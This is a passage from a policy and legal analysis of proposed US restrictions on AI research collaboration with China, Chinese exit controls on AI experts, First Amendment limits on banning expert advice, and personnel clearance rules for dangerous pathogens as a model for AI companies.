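Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wanted a ban that did not depend on military links. He introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act on January 29, 2025, shortly after a low-cost model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused American technology stocks to fall. In his office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), he said that American economic superiority meant "cutting China off from American ingenuity". The announcement describes the research ban as a rule for American companies, but the bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), also binds individuals.

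The ban would apply to US citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals such as refugees, and to American companies, universities and research institutions. It would not apply to everyone in the country, as Section 744.6 does. A Chinese doctoral student in Boston could work with her old university in Shanghai, but her American supervisor could not.

The bill would bar the people it covers from intentionally doing AI research or development inside China, or anywhere for or with an "entity of concern". It defines that term to include the Chinese government, every university, laboratory and company organized under Chinese law, and companies based or mainly traded in China. Hong Kong and Macau count as China. A separate prohibition covers transferring information about AI research to or from these entities, or directly to or from China. An American who improved her California employer's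 model while in Shanghai would break the first prohibition, even if no Chinese organization took part.

The research ban has no exception for published work and no licensing procedure, so people cannot apply for permission as they can under Section 744.6.

An individual who broke the research ban could be fined up to $1 million. She would also lose any license, contract, grant or public benefit from a federal agency, and could not receive federal financial assistance for five years. A company or university would face the same exclusions and a fine of up to $100 million. The government could also sue for a civil fine of the same size and for three times its damages and costs. The research ban carries no prison term, though the bill's separate ban on importing and exporting AI technology carries the criminal penalties of export law.

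For many academics, losing federal grants would be worse than a modest fine. A conviction could be worse still for permanent residents, who could be deported because the bill would add the offense to the federal list of aggravated felonies. Two colleagues who did the same work could therefore receive very different punishments if only one was a citizen.

Guilt would probably be easier to prove under Hawley's research ban than under the arms export law. Under that law, prosecutors had to show that J. Reece Roth, the professor convicted over his drone research, knew his conduct was unlawful. Hawley's ban requires only that a person act intentionally, so a researcher who had never heard of it would have little protection.

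The bill has made no progress. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists one sponsor, a referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee and no amendments. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it becomes law first.

### The case against the bill

Gupta and Reddie (2025), of the University of California, Berkeley, predicted in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill would probably not pass without heavy changes. They also objected that it defines AI to include any software that uses computation to determine outcomes or interact with people, which they said covers all software. A payroll program would arguably qualify. The definition would give prosecutors enormous discretion and leave researchers with almost no idea what the law covered.

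They also point out that American AI companies already depend on code from China. Engineers at Chinese institutions have contributed to PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, and to NumPy, which handles much of the underlying mathematics. The import ban would leave American developers to find out which parts of their software came from China, something government and industry still struggle to do. On the export side, Gupta and Reddie argue that a researcher who published her code could be responsible for an export if a Chinese institution downloaded it.

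Gupta and Reddie report that about 19 percent of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while 10 percent of Chinese AI publications have an American one. Both percentages count much the same joint papers, so the American percentage is higher mainly because China publishes more papers overall. The figures therefore do not support Gupta and Reddie's inference that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than Chinese researchers seek out American ones. They do show that a complete separation would affect a larger share of American research than of Chinese research.

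Gupta and Reddie ask whether a university could be liable for letting Chinese students work in its AI laboratories. The bill would generally allow this if a student worked only for the American university. But many doctoral students are still finishing papers with their former universities, and a supervisor who helped with one might be collaborating with an entity of concern. A university's safest policy would be to admit fewer Chinese students, although the bill does not require that.

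According to the article, the government also probably couldn't enforce such a broad ban, because the Justice and Commerce teams in technology centers are "threadbare" and the government lacks AI experts. This is hard to reconcile with the warning that the bill would kill open-source development, unless people would obey the ban out of fear, as the chip industry's reaction in 2022 suggests many would.

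### A paper with a Chinese co-author

Suppose a professor in Ohio, a US citizen, is writing a paper with a colleague at a Chinese university. They have found a way to train image-recognition models with fewer labeled pictures. They exchange code and unpublished results by email, plan to publish everything, and have accepted no restrictions on publication.

Under current law, she probably needs no license, because their results are fundamental research and she knows of no connection to weapons or military intelligence. If her colleague mentions that a military-intelligence institute is paying for his half of the project, she must get a license before continuing, even though they plan to publish everything.

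The 2025 guidance gives her a reason to ask questions earlier. If the two professors are training a model for the Chinese university, she should find out what the university will do with it. If BIS had adopted its wider 2024 proposal, funding from an ordinary army unit could have been enough to require a license.

Under Hawley's bill, an American researcher would break the law as soon as she began joint research with a colleague at a Chinese university, and again when she emailed him results. This would be true even if their model identified crop diseases and they published the paper openly. If the colleague moved to a university in Singapore and cut his ties with Chinese institutions, they could lawfully continue the work there, even though he would have the same knowledge.

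The breach would be unusually easy to notice because the paper's first page would give both authors' names and employers. People who collaborate in secret would not publish that evidence. The bill would therefore be easiest to enforce against open academic research, where the government has the least reason to suspect anyone is hiding something.

### China's travel controls

The Chinese government has recently focused on keeping AI experts in China. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had needed official approval to travel abroad since earlier that year, according to the Taiwanese news article *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). By the time of the report, officials had also told some founders and executives that their spouses and children needed approval, even for short trips. Not everyone affected was barred from leaving,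 and it was unclear whether the same rules applied to every family. Similar limits had previously applied mostly to managers of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some top academics.

In March 2025, news outlets reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. This is legally different from an exit ban. Writing about public officials, Song and Guan, lawyers who advise Chinese companies, explain that an employer keeping travel documents is an internal matter, while border officers enforce an exit ban only after a government body has formally imposed it. But an employee without a passport still can't board an international flight.

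Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore before Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company for a reported $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned the two founders about possible violations of investment rules and then told them not to leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within the country, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*.

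China blocked Manus's sale to Meta in April. By August Manus was returning to independent operation, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that Chinese authorities routinely stop people from leaving when they may be subject to an investigation. The exit bans probably strengthened the government's position, since they kept the founders where officials could reach them throughout the review. But the government could also pressure the companies directly, so the bans may not have decided the outcome.

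A regulation that took effect on September 15, 2026 gave some exit bans a stronger legal basis. According to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), officials may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if she has violated export control, technology-transfer or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The provision sets no maximum length for the ban. Officials must normally give her written reasons and tell her how to challenge the decision, but they need not do either if an explanation could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

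Lawyers and analysts disagree about how far the regulation goes. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), from the Japanese export-control organization CISTEC, describes the regulation as a clear legal basis for exit bans whenever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken a specific export law. Song and Guan argue that officials cannot use the technology provision against people merely because of their job or employer. The wording supports Song and Guan because it requires a violation, although the "other" rules that a person could violate might include a great deal. If they are right, the provision does not authorize the reported approval system for leading AI staff, which must rest on some other power or on informal pressure. Political scientist Chong Ja Ian said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders would learn how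 China applied the rules only once there were cases.

China's travel controls make violations easier to detect than the American rules do, because a border officer can see an engineer trying to leave, while BIS cannot see what Ortiz does in an office in Beijing. The officer can also stop the engineer before he passes on his skill, which was no longer possible by the time the United States charged the pilot Daniel Duggan. The controls are less useful against remote work, since an engineer who cannot leave Hangzhou may still be able to advise a foreign laboratory over an encrypted call.

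Exit restrictions also affect people who have done nothing wrong, including children. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report, says the policy may make ambitious specialists choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. Some may leave before they become important enough to need permission, and Chinese researchers already abroad have a new reason not to return.

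### Linwei Ding and trade secrets

The United States has convicted an AI engineer of helping China, but not under a rule restricting services. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers to a personal account. While still at Google, he worked with Chinese technology companies and founded one of his own. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

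Trade-secret law protects information that has economic value because it is not generally known, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Stealing a trade secret is economic espionage if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. Ding's crime was taking the files, so prosecutors could use the copies and Google's records of his uploads as evidence, and they did not have to prove that he had designed anything for a Chinese company.

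If Ding had left Google without taking any files and used only his general skill at a Chinese company, trade-secret law would normally have allowed the work. Section 744.6 might have prohibited it, but only if he was a US person at the time and knew of a link to weapons or military intelligence. Hawley's bill would have covered the job if he was a citizen or permanent resident, even if he used nothing he had learned at Google.

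Trade-secret law also depends on the owner's wishes. If Google had given the same files to a Chinese partner, the transfer would not have been theft, although it might have broken export rules. Trade-secret law protects a company's investment but does not require the company to keep dangerous methods secret.

### What these measures would do for safety

If Hawley's bill became law and everyone obeyed it, American researchers would stop helping Chinese ones, but laboratories in both countries could continue whatever they were building. The law might reduce the danger if Chinese developers fell behind and American companies used the extra time to be more careful. But the bill doesn't require this, and the companies could use a larger lead to build more capable systems instead.

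The separation might not slow China much either. Gupta and Reddie describe MindSpore, an alternative to PyTorch that Chinese researchers have developed almost entirely on their own. It appears to be advancing at a similar rate to PyTorch, measured by the number of code contributions. This measure is crude, since many small corrections can matter less than one good idea, but it suggests that Chinese developers could replace at least some of what they lost.

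The bill would make some safety work illegal. An American could not help a Chinese company test whether its model gave useful instructions for making a biological weapon, because testing a model to improve it is a form of development. A laboratory in California could not import the model to test it independently. Neither ban has an exception for safety research, so American researchers would probably know less about the dangers of Chinese AI.

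China's travel controls have a different weakness. They keep experts near the laboratories where they can do the most advanced work, because the government wants that work to continue. A government that wanted to stop the work could still use the system's method of identifying which researchers matter, which officials must do before requiring them to ask for permission to travel. Barnett and Scher's proposal to steer key experts toward safer work would also require identifying them.

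A US rule restricting researchers' services for safety would have to cover domestic work. BIS could not write such a rule under its existing powers over US persons, which depend on a connection to weapons programs or foreign government services. CSET suggested that controls on people's activities could help when officials cannot define a clear technical threshold for dangerous AI. That works when the law can identify a forbidden client, such as a foreign intelligence agency. To restrict an American researcher's work for an American company, Congress would have to define the dangerous research itself.

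## Free-speech limits: encryption, expert advice and sanctions

If Congress restricted dangerous AI research, the law would have to survive the First Amendment, because much of what researchers do for others is talking and writing. CSET thinks controls on US persons avoid the problem of prior restraint, because the controls regulate conduct. On this view, even if the government could not stop an engineer from publishing a method, it could still stop her from using it on a client's machines.

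That distinction works well for parts of Ortiz's job, such as running experiments. But explaining to a client's staff why their last run failed is also a service, and it is entirely speech.

How hard a rule is to defend depends on how judges classify it. If it restricts speech because of its subject or message, they apply *strict scrutiny*, and the government must prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If the rule's purpose is unrelated to what people say, they apply *intermediate scrutiny*, and the government must show that the rule serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Requiring a license before someone speaks raises a separate objection, because judges apply a heavy presumption against prior restraints.

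### Encryption code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, source code and a set of English instructions, and asked the State Department whether he could publish them. The department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed an export license for all three. Bernstein sued in February 1995. A few months later the department conceded that the paper was unrestricted.

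Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to protest the export rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn an input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd, so he showed in less than four pages of code how to build an encryption system around a hash function. The code left out the hash function and couldn't encrypt anything without one.

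In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer. The majority replied that programmers also write source code for other people to read, and that speech does not lose its protection just because it has a practical use.

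The licensing system failed because it gave officials too much freedom. They could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard the majority considered hardly any constraint. They had 90 days to decide, but could escape the deadline by referring the application to the president. An applicant could not challenge a final refusal in court.

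Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that exporting encryption code is more like conduct than speech because most people who receive it want to keep their messages secret and don't care to discuss how it works. He accepted that Bernstein might win a narrower case about his own academic work. The same disagreement would arise over code for training AI models, which can both explain a method and carry it out.

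Lawyers still mention the Bernstein ruling, but it is not a binding precedent. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place, and the case went back to the trial court (*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, 2003). By then the government had loosened its rules. In October 2002 its lawyer told the court that regulators did not want researchers to email them "every time they change something in an algorithm" (Bernstein, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, 2003). The trial judge relied on such assurances and dismissed the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. She said Bernstein could return if the government made a concrete threat to enforce them against him.

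The other encryption appeal produced a ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he submitted were controlled. He could send a printed chapter of his textbook abroad without a license, but would need a license to send an electronic copy if it contained controlled code.

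In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges added that courts should consider what code does when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it. Because the Commerce Department had just amended the encryption rules, the judges sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the rules passed this test.

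That October, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000), as BIS was then called, loosened the rules further, saying it intended to release free, publicly available software from control. The government gave up much of the policy before either appeals court ruled on the amended version.

### The old ban on helping with encryption

The encryption regulations also contained a services rule. From December 1996, section 744.9 required US persons to get the Commerce Department's permission before giving foreigners technical assistance, including training, with the intent to help them develop or make encryption products abroad. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003) applied to strong encryption of any kind, so an American might have needed permission to help a foreign bank protect its customers' accounts. This is probably the closest American precedent for a services rule on general-purpose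 AI, because it covered a civilian technology and did not require any link to a weapon or a spy agency.

The rule also had an exception that an AI version could copy. Teaching or discussing cryptography, for example in a classroom or a technical standards group, did not by itself establish the forbidden intent, even if foreigners were present. A professor could explain an encryption method to a class that included a student from Brazil, but she might have needed permission to help him build a product for his employer in São Paulo.

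BIS removed the rule in October 2008. Its *Encryption Simplification* (2008) explained that the ordinary controls on exporting technology already covered technical assistance, and its *Encryption Simplification Rule* (2009) confirmed the change. No judge had forced BIS to remove the rule. Neither the *Bernstein* nor the *Junger* opinion discussed section 744.9, so its survival for almost twelve years is little evidence of whether it was constitutional.

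### Training and advice for terrorist groups

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled directly on expert help in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign group that the State Department has designated as a terrorist organization. Support includes training, expert advice and services, and the penalty is up to 15 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result. Two American citizens and six American organizations wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group fighting the Turkish government, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations.

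The Court rejected the government's argument, much like CSET's, that the law regulated conduct. The law defined training as teaching a "specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge", so whether the plaintiffs could speak to the PKK depended on what they said. The Court compared the case to that of Paul Cohen, whom California had convicted of disturbing the peace for wearing a jacket with an offensive slogan. A ban on disturbing the peace normally regulates conduct, but Cohen had broken it only through his message. Similarly, if an expert breaks a services rule just by giving advice, the rule restricts her speech.

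The plaintiffs still lost, six to three. Congress had found that any contribution to a foreign terrorist group helps it commit crimes, and the majority accepted this. It reasoned that peaceful help could free up money for violence, make the group look legitimate and damage relations with allies such as Turkey. The PKK might also use negotiations to gain time before new attacks. The majority deferred to the government on these facts and did not require it to prove that the planned lessons would lead to an attack.

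Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, would have allowed punishment for such speech only if the speaker knew or intended that it would assist terrorism. Cole (2013) wrote that the Court "appeared to retreat dramatically" from its earlier protection of speech and association.

The majority limited its decision in several ways. The law applied only to designated foreign groups, which could challenge their designation in court, and covered only support that people gave in coordination with a group or under its direction. The plaintiffs remained free to join the PKK, praise it and campaign independently for its goals. The majority also said it was not suggesting that Congress could extend the ban to domestic organizations. The decision would therefore help the government defend a ban on advising a Chinese military laboratory much more than a ban on advising an AI company in San Francisco.

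*Holder* offers little help to people who are unsure what a rule covers. The plaintiffs argued that words like "training" were too vague and asked whether a geography course would count. The Court replied that people whose own plans clearly fall under a law cannot challenge it as vague by pointing to harder cases. It also declined to say how closely someone must work with a group before her advocacy becomes a service. An engineer in one of those harder cases may have to risk prosecution or give up the work.

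### Advising the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's investigations of American and Israeli personnel. Trump's order prohibited anyone from providing "services" for Khan's benefit, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million criminal fine.

Two American human rights advocates stopped working with Khan's office immediately, though neither was helping with a case against an American or an Israeli. Matthew Smith held back evidence of atrocities against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, including some that Khan's investigators had requested. Akila Radhakrishnan stopped helping Afghan partners provide evidence of sexual crimes by the Taliban.

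The *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, July 2025) blocked the government from enforcing the services ban against the plaintiffs. The judge did not decide whether strict scrutiny applied, because the ban failed even intermediate scrutiny. The government said it wanted to protect American and allied personnel from prosecution, but the ban covered help with every investigation. The government did not explain how evidence about Myanmar would affect Americans, and it could have banned only services connected with the cases it objected to. A federal judge in New York had blocked a nearly identical order in 2021 for similar reasons.

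The Maine ruling is a preliminary finding that Smith and Radhakrishnan would probably win, and the docket in *Smith v. Trump*, compiled by Mustafa, Tan and Elsheikh (2025), shows that the government asked the court to dismiss the case that September. But the ruling is a serious warning for rules that ban all help to a particular client. In *Holder*, the government explained how help with peaceful work would strengthen a group's violence. It could argue something similar about a military-intelligence laboratory, since an engineer who improves one project frees colleagues for another. It would have much more trouble making that argument about every university in China, as Senator Hawley's bill would require.

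Smith and Radhakrishnan also relied on the sanctions law itself, which bars the president from restricting exports of "information or informational materials". The judge thought it was too early to decide that claim. If a president used the same law to stop Americans from helping foreign AI laboratories, a researcher who had only sent a paper abroad could make the same argument.

### When a professional only talks

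A government might try to avoid these problems by licensing AI researchers and treating their advice as part of a regulated profession. The Supreme Court made that harder in 2026. Colorado had prohibited licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law. Two lower courts let the law stand for the time being because they considered it a regulation of professional conduct, which needed only a rational basis.

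On March 31, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in *Chiles v. Salazar* by eight votes to one and sent the case back. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that Chiles's speech did not become conduct just because Colorado called it a treatment, and that licensed professionals have much the same right to speak as everyone else.

The Court left some room for laws that affect speech only incidentally. A government may restrict speech that is closely tied to separate, unlawful conduct, or restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the message. This suggests that Congress could more easily punish an expert for telling a team how to carry out a dangerous kind of training if it first made that training illegal. A ban on the advice alone, with the training still legal, would look much more like the one in Colorado.

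*Chiles* may not apply fully to AI rules, though. Colorado let counselors support a young person's gender transition but not discourage it, so its law favored one viewpoint. A ban on explaining how to train very large models would restrict a subject without favoring a viewpoint, so it would probably be somewhat easier to defend. The Court also said that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications. Requiring AI engineers to pass an exam would therefore be easier to defend than forbidding them to give certain advice.

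Critics think the decision goes too far. In a SCOTUSblog column, one critic asked whether states could still regulate any professional speech, giving the example of a law against therapists advising patients to kill themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argued that the ruling sharply reduces the law's power over professionals' speech, but noted that Gorsuch claimed to limit it to treatments consisting only of speech. Most AI engineers do more than talk, since they also write and run code.

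### Four things an AI researcher might do

**Paid engineering for a foreign military.** If Ortiz took the military-intelligence job in Beijing, the license requirement in section 744.6 would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. Her code may express ideas, but the client is paying for a working system, and the government objects to what that system will do. Even under strict scrutiny, the government could rely on *Holder*, because she would be working under the direction of a foreign client she knows is dangerous. Her help would also contribute to the harm more directly than the lessons in international law at issue in *Holder*.

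The presumption of refusal and the limits on court challenges are easier to attack than the restriction itself. The *Bernstein* majority objected to similar features, but that case concerned a system that required permission to publish. Judges would probably be more tolerant of a rule requiring a license to work for a foreign army.

**Unpaid advice to a foreign laboratory.** Suppose Ortiz stays in California and spends an hour on a video call telling a friend at a Beijing laboratory why its training runs keep failing. She sends no code and gets no money. Her advice would probably still count as a service, because the dictionary definition the Court quoted in *Holder* includes an act done for someone else's benefit. But her only activity is giving information, so CSET's distinction between activities and information doesn't work here. A license requirement would mean she needs official permission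 to have the conversation.

A ban would probably survive if the laboratory belonged to the Chinese military and Ortiz knew it. If it belonged to an ordinary commercial company, the ban would probably fail unless the government could show that help with the company's civilian projects also advanced dangerous ones. The government would no doubt cite military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy that BIS used to justify its chip rule. The *Holder* majority might have accepted that explanation, while the Maine judge would probably have asked for evidence about the particular kind of help. This is the hardest of the four cases to predict.

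If Ortiz's friend worked in San Francisco, the government would lose most of the support it gets from *Holder*. Its position would be much stronger if Congress had already made the laboratory's training runs illegal.

**Publishing a training method.** Suppose Ortiz posts a paper explaining how to train models with half as many chips. She is not working for anyone, and the *Holder* majority expressly declined to approve limits on independent speech. Requiring her to get a license first would probably be an unconstitutional prior restraint. According to the *Bernstein* majority, the government could justify such a restraint on security grounds only by proving that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Ortiz's paper would do harm only if someone else obtained the chips, trained a dangerous model and misused or lost control of it.

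Congress could instead let her publish and punish her afterwards. That would avoid the objection to prior restraint, but whether the law applied would still depend on the content of her paper, so it would have to pass strict scrutiny.

Courts might uphold a narrow ban on publishing something immediately dangerous, such as instructions that let anyone modify a freely available model to design biological weapons. In 1979 a federal judge applied this kind of security exception to temporarily stop a magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work.

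The government would also have a better case for restricting the release of a finished model than for restricting a paper. The *Junger* decision lets judges consider what code does, and the *Bernstein* majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code, the strings of ones and zeros that a computer executes. Model weights, like object code, are hard for people to read. But a ban on releasing weights would cover only the item and leave Ortiz's knowledge unregulated.

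Suppose Ortiz teaches efficient training at an American university and a third of her students are Chinese. A ban on the course would probably fail, because it would depend on the subject she taught and she would not be working for a foreign organization. The distinction in *Holder* between specific skills and general knowledge would not protect her, since training a model is clearly a specific skill. Her best defense is that she is teaching a university class, not helping a dangerous client.

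Professors may still worry about whom they can teach. According to ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, Junger feared that the encryption rules would prevent him from accepting foreign students. The exception for teaching in section 744.9 could have reassured him about the ban on technical assistance, although the separate controls on software still applied. An AI rule could include the same exception without becoming much less effective, because a student can usually learn what a university course teaches from books. If a foreign army hired Ortiz to give the same lectures to its engineers, the government could probably require a license.

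### How far this is an American problem

The First Amendment binds only American governments. Other democracies also protect speech, but many allow more restrictions on it for security reasons. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, lists national security among the grounds for limiting expression. The *Holder* majority noted that Turkey prosecuted people for supporting the PKK even if they helped only with lawful activities.

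A treaty that required every country to ban the same research could therefore face more legal obstacles in the United States than elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would prohibit teaching and publishing some AI research, the two acts that American judges would be least likely to let the government ban.

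## Personal clearance in biology laboratories and AI companies

The First Amendment protects explaining a dangerous method much more strongly than handling dangerous material. The US government can therefore require personal approval before anyone handles the material, as it has since 2003 for anthrax, Ebola and dozens of other pathogens and toxins. The requirement applies to citizens as well as foreigners, and to purely domestic research, which export controls mostly don't cover.

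AI companies face no such requirement, but export rules restrict what their foreign employees may see. For two weeks in June 2026, these rules kept Anthropic's foreign staff from accessing the company's most capable models.

### The FBI check on each biologist

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria on faked letterhead. He could legally own them, and he pleaded guilty only to wire fraud. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the American rules to this episode. Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and co-chaired the committee that designed the first version of the rules. That version covered only laboratories that shipped or received listed pathogens. After someone mailed anthrax spores to senators and journalists in 2001, the FBI asked the CDC which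 laboratories held the bacterium and got a list that was probably incomplete. Congress then extended the rules to everyone who possessed a listed pathogen.

The CDC and the Agriculture Department now run the system as the Federal Select Agent Program. Its list includes the organisms that cause plague and smallpox, toxins such as ricin, and diseases of livestock and crops. An institution must register and pass an inspection. It then names each person with a legitimate need for access, and the FBI searches electronic records for anything that disqualifies them. By late 2004 the FBI routinely finished these checks within 45 days. Approval lasts three years.

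The law denies access to people who have been convicted of, or are under indictment for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. It also bars fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people in the country unlawfully, people with a dishonorable discharge, and anyone whom a court has committed to a mental institution. Citizens of countries that the State Department considers sponsors of terrorism cannot get access unless they are permanent residents. Officials can also refuse someone whom an intelligence or law enforcement agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. A Chinese citizen who is in the country legally can therefore work with anthrax if none of these grounds applies to her.

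At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The program granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions, and three used illegal drugs. Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost. In the previous nine years, the program refused between 10 and 30 people a year.

Fewer than one decision in 200 was a refusal, but the check may still be useful, because people who expect to fail probably don't apply and employers have little reason to nominate them. There had been few known thefts for the check to prevent, and it is hard to find evidence that it has stopped an attack. Morse cites a review of 727 incident reports from 2004 to 2010 that found no thefts and one confirmed loss, a shipment that the FBI thought a courier company had destroyed.

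The approval also covers only the material, so a biologist who fails the check can still advise another laboratory. Someone with modest training can isolate many of the listed organisms from nature. Openly released AI models would leave a similar gap in a clearance rule for AI companies, because anyone can download them without passing a company's checks.

### What the rules cost research

Dias and colleagues tried to measure how much the rules hindered research in a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, excluding those the rules would not affect, such as reviews, and compared the totals with research funding recorded in two grant databases. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not on the list, to see how output per dollar was changing elsewhere. The figures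 below come from Morse, except for the last column, which is calculated from them.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, gave the anthrax figures in The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. The study put the overall increase in cost at two to five times. But research on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. If the same trend affected the other two fields, the unexplained increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

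Even those smaller numbers probably overstate the effect of the rules on anthrax research. The same rules applied to both organisms, so something else must explain at least part of the difference between them. The most likely explanation is the funding that followed the 2001 anthrax letters. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research being funded, and that animal experiments in high-containment laboratories are expensive. A grant for a vaccine trial in monkeys produces fewer papers than one for work in test tubes, whether or not the researchers need an FBI check. The rules may also have made less difference to Ebola researchers, who already worked under the strictest containment. The study can't separate these explanations, or distinguish the effect of the personal check from that of inventories, locks and paperwork.

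Total output rose after 2002 despite the loss of efficiency, because funding increased. New scientists entered the field, though many did not stay, and international collaboration on anthrax declined. This suggests that a clearance rule could reduce how much frontier AI research each dollar buys without slowing the research overall, since companies that can raise more money can make up for the delay by spending more.

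Researchers complained mostly about money and time. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of those working with listed agents said they had spent research funds on required security upgrades, and over 20 percent said the rules affected their collaborations. Yet in a later survey, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the agents should be regulated, and they rated the FBI check the most effective part of the system. They may like the check partly because it takes them much less effort than counting vials every week.

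### Thomas Butler and Bruce Ivins

Thomas Butler, the plague researcher at Texas Tech who was convicted of export violations before J. Reece Roth was, was probably the kind of scientist the program was meant to clear. In January 2003 he reported 30 vials of plague bacteria missing from his laboratory. FBI agents arrived within hours, and Butler eventually told them he had accidentally destroyed the vials. According to the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Butler* (2005), prosecutors charged him with 69 crimes, many of them for concealing drug company payments from his university.

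The jury acquitted Butler of lying to the FBI and of most of the plague charges. It convicted him on 44 financial counts and three counts over a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania, which he had sent without an export license and labeled "laboratory materials". He had a document in his office saying that he needed a permit, and he had correctly shipped dangerous goods more than 30 times before. The sentencing judge thought the Commerce Department would have granted the permit if Butler had asked. The judge cut a possible nine-year sentence to two years, Malakoff reported in *Science*.

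None of Butler's convictions was for breaking the clearance rule, and an FBI records check would not have predicted what he did. His case matters more for its effect on other scientists. In the survey that was favorable to the FBI check, many respondents worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Miller reports in *Thomas Butler loses appeal* that when Butler lost his appeal, a National Academy of Sciences committee was discussing how to help him find a job after prison.

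Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, is the more serious case, because he had approved access and the FBI concluded that he was a murderer. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) attributes the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and sickened 17, to him alone. Investigators traced the spores to a flask in his care. They had earlier suspected his former colleague Steven Hatfill, but cleared him after establishing that he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept.

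Ivins killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no jury weighed the evidence. A National Research Council committee later found that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011).

The attacks happened before the FBI began checking individual biologists, so they don't show that the check failed, but what happened afterwards is more worrying. The Army gave Ivins a security clearance in September 2004 and did not revoke his access to the anthrax strain until November 2007, after the FBI raided his house. A panel of experts found that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from the start. According to CBS News' *Panel: Security Probe Missed Clues In Anthrax Case*, he left this history off his annual medical forms, but he named a former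 psychiatrist on other forms and signed waivers that would have opened his records. Investigators never interviewed her. In his last months at the laboratory, many colleagues saw his condition getting worse and did not report it.

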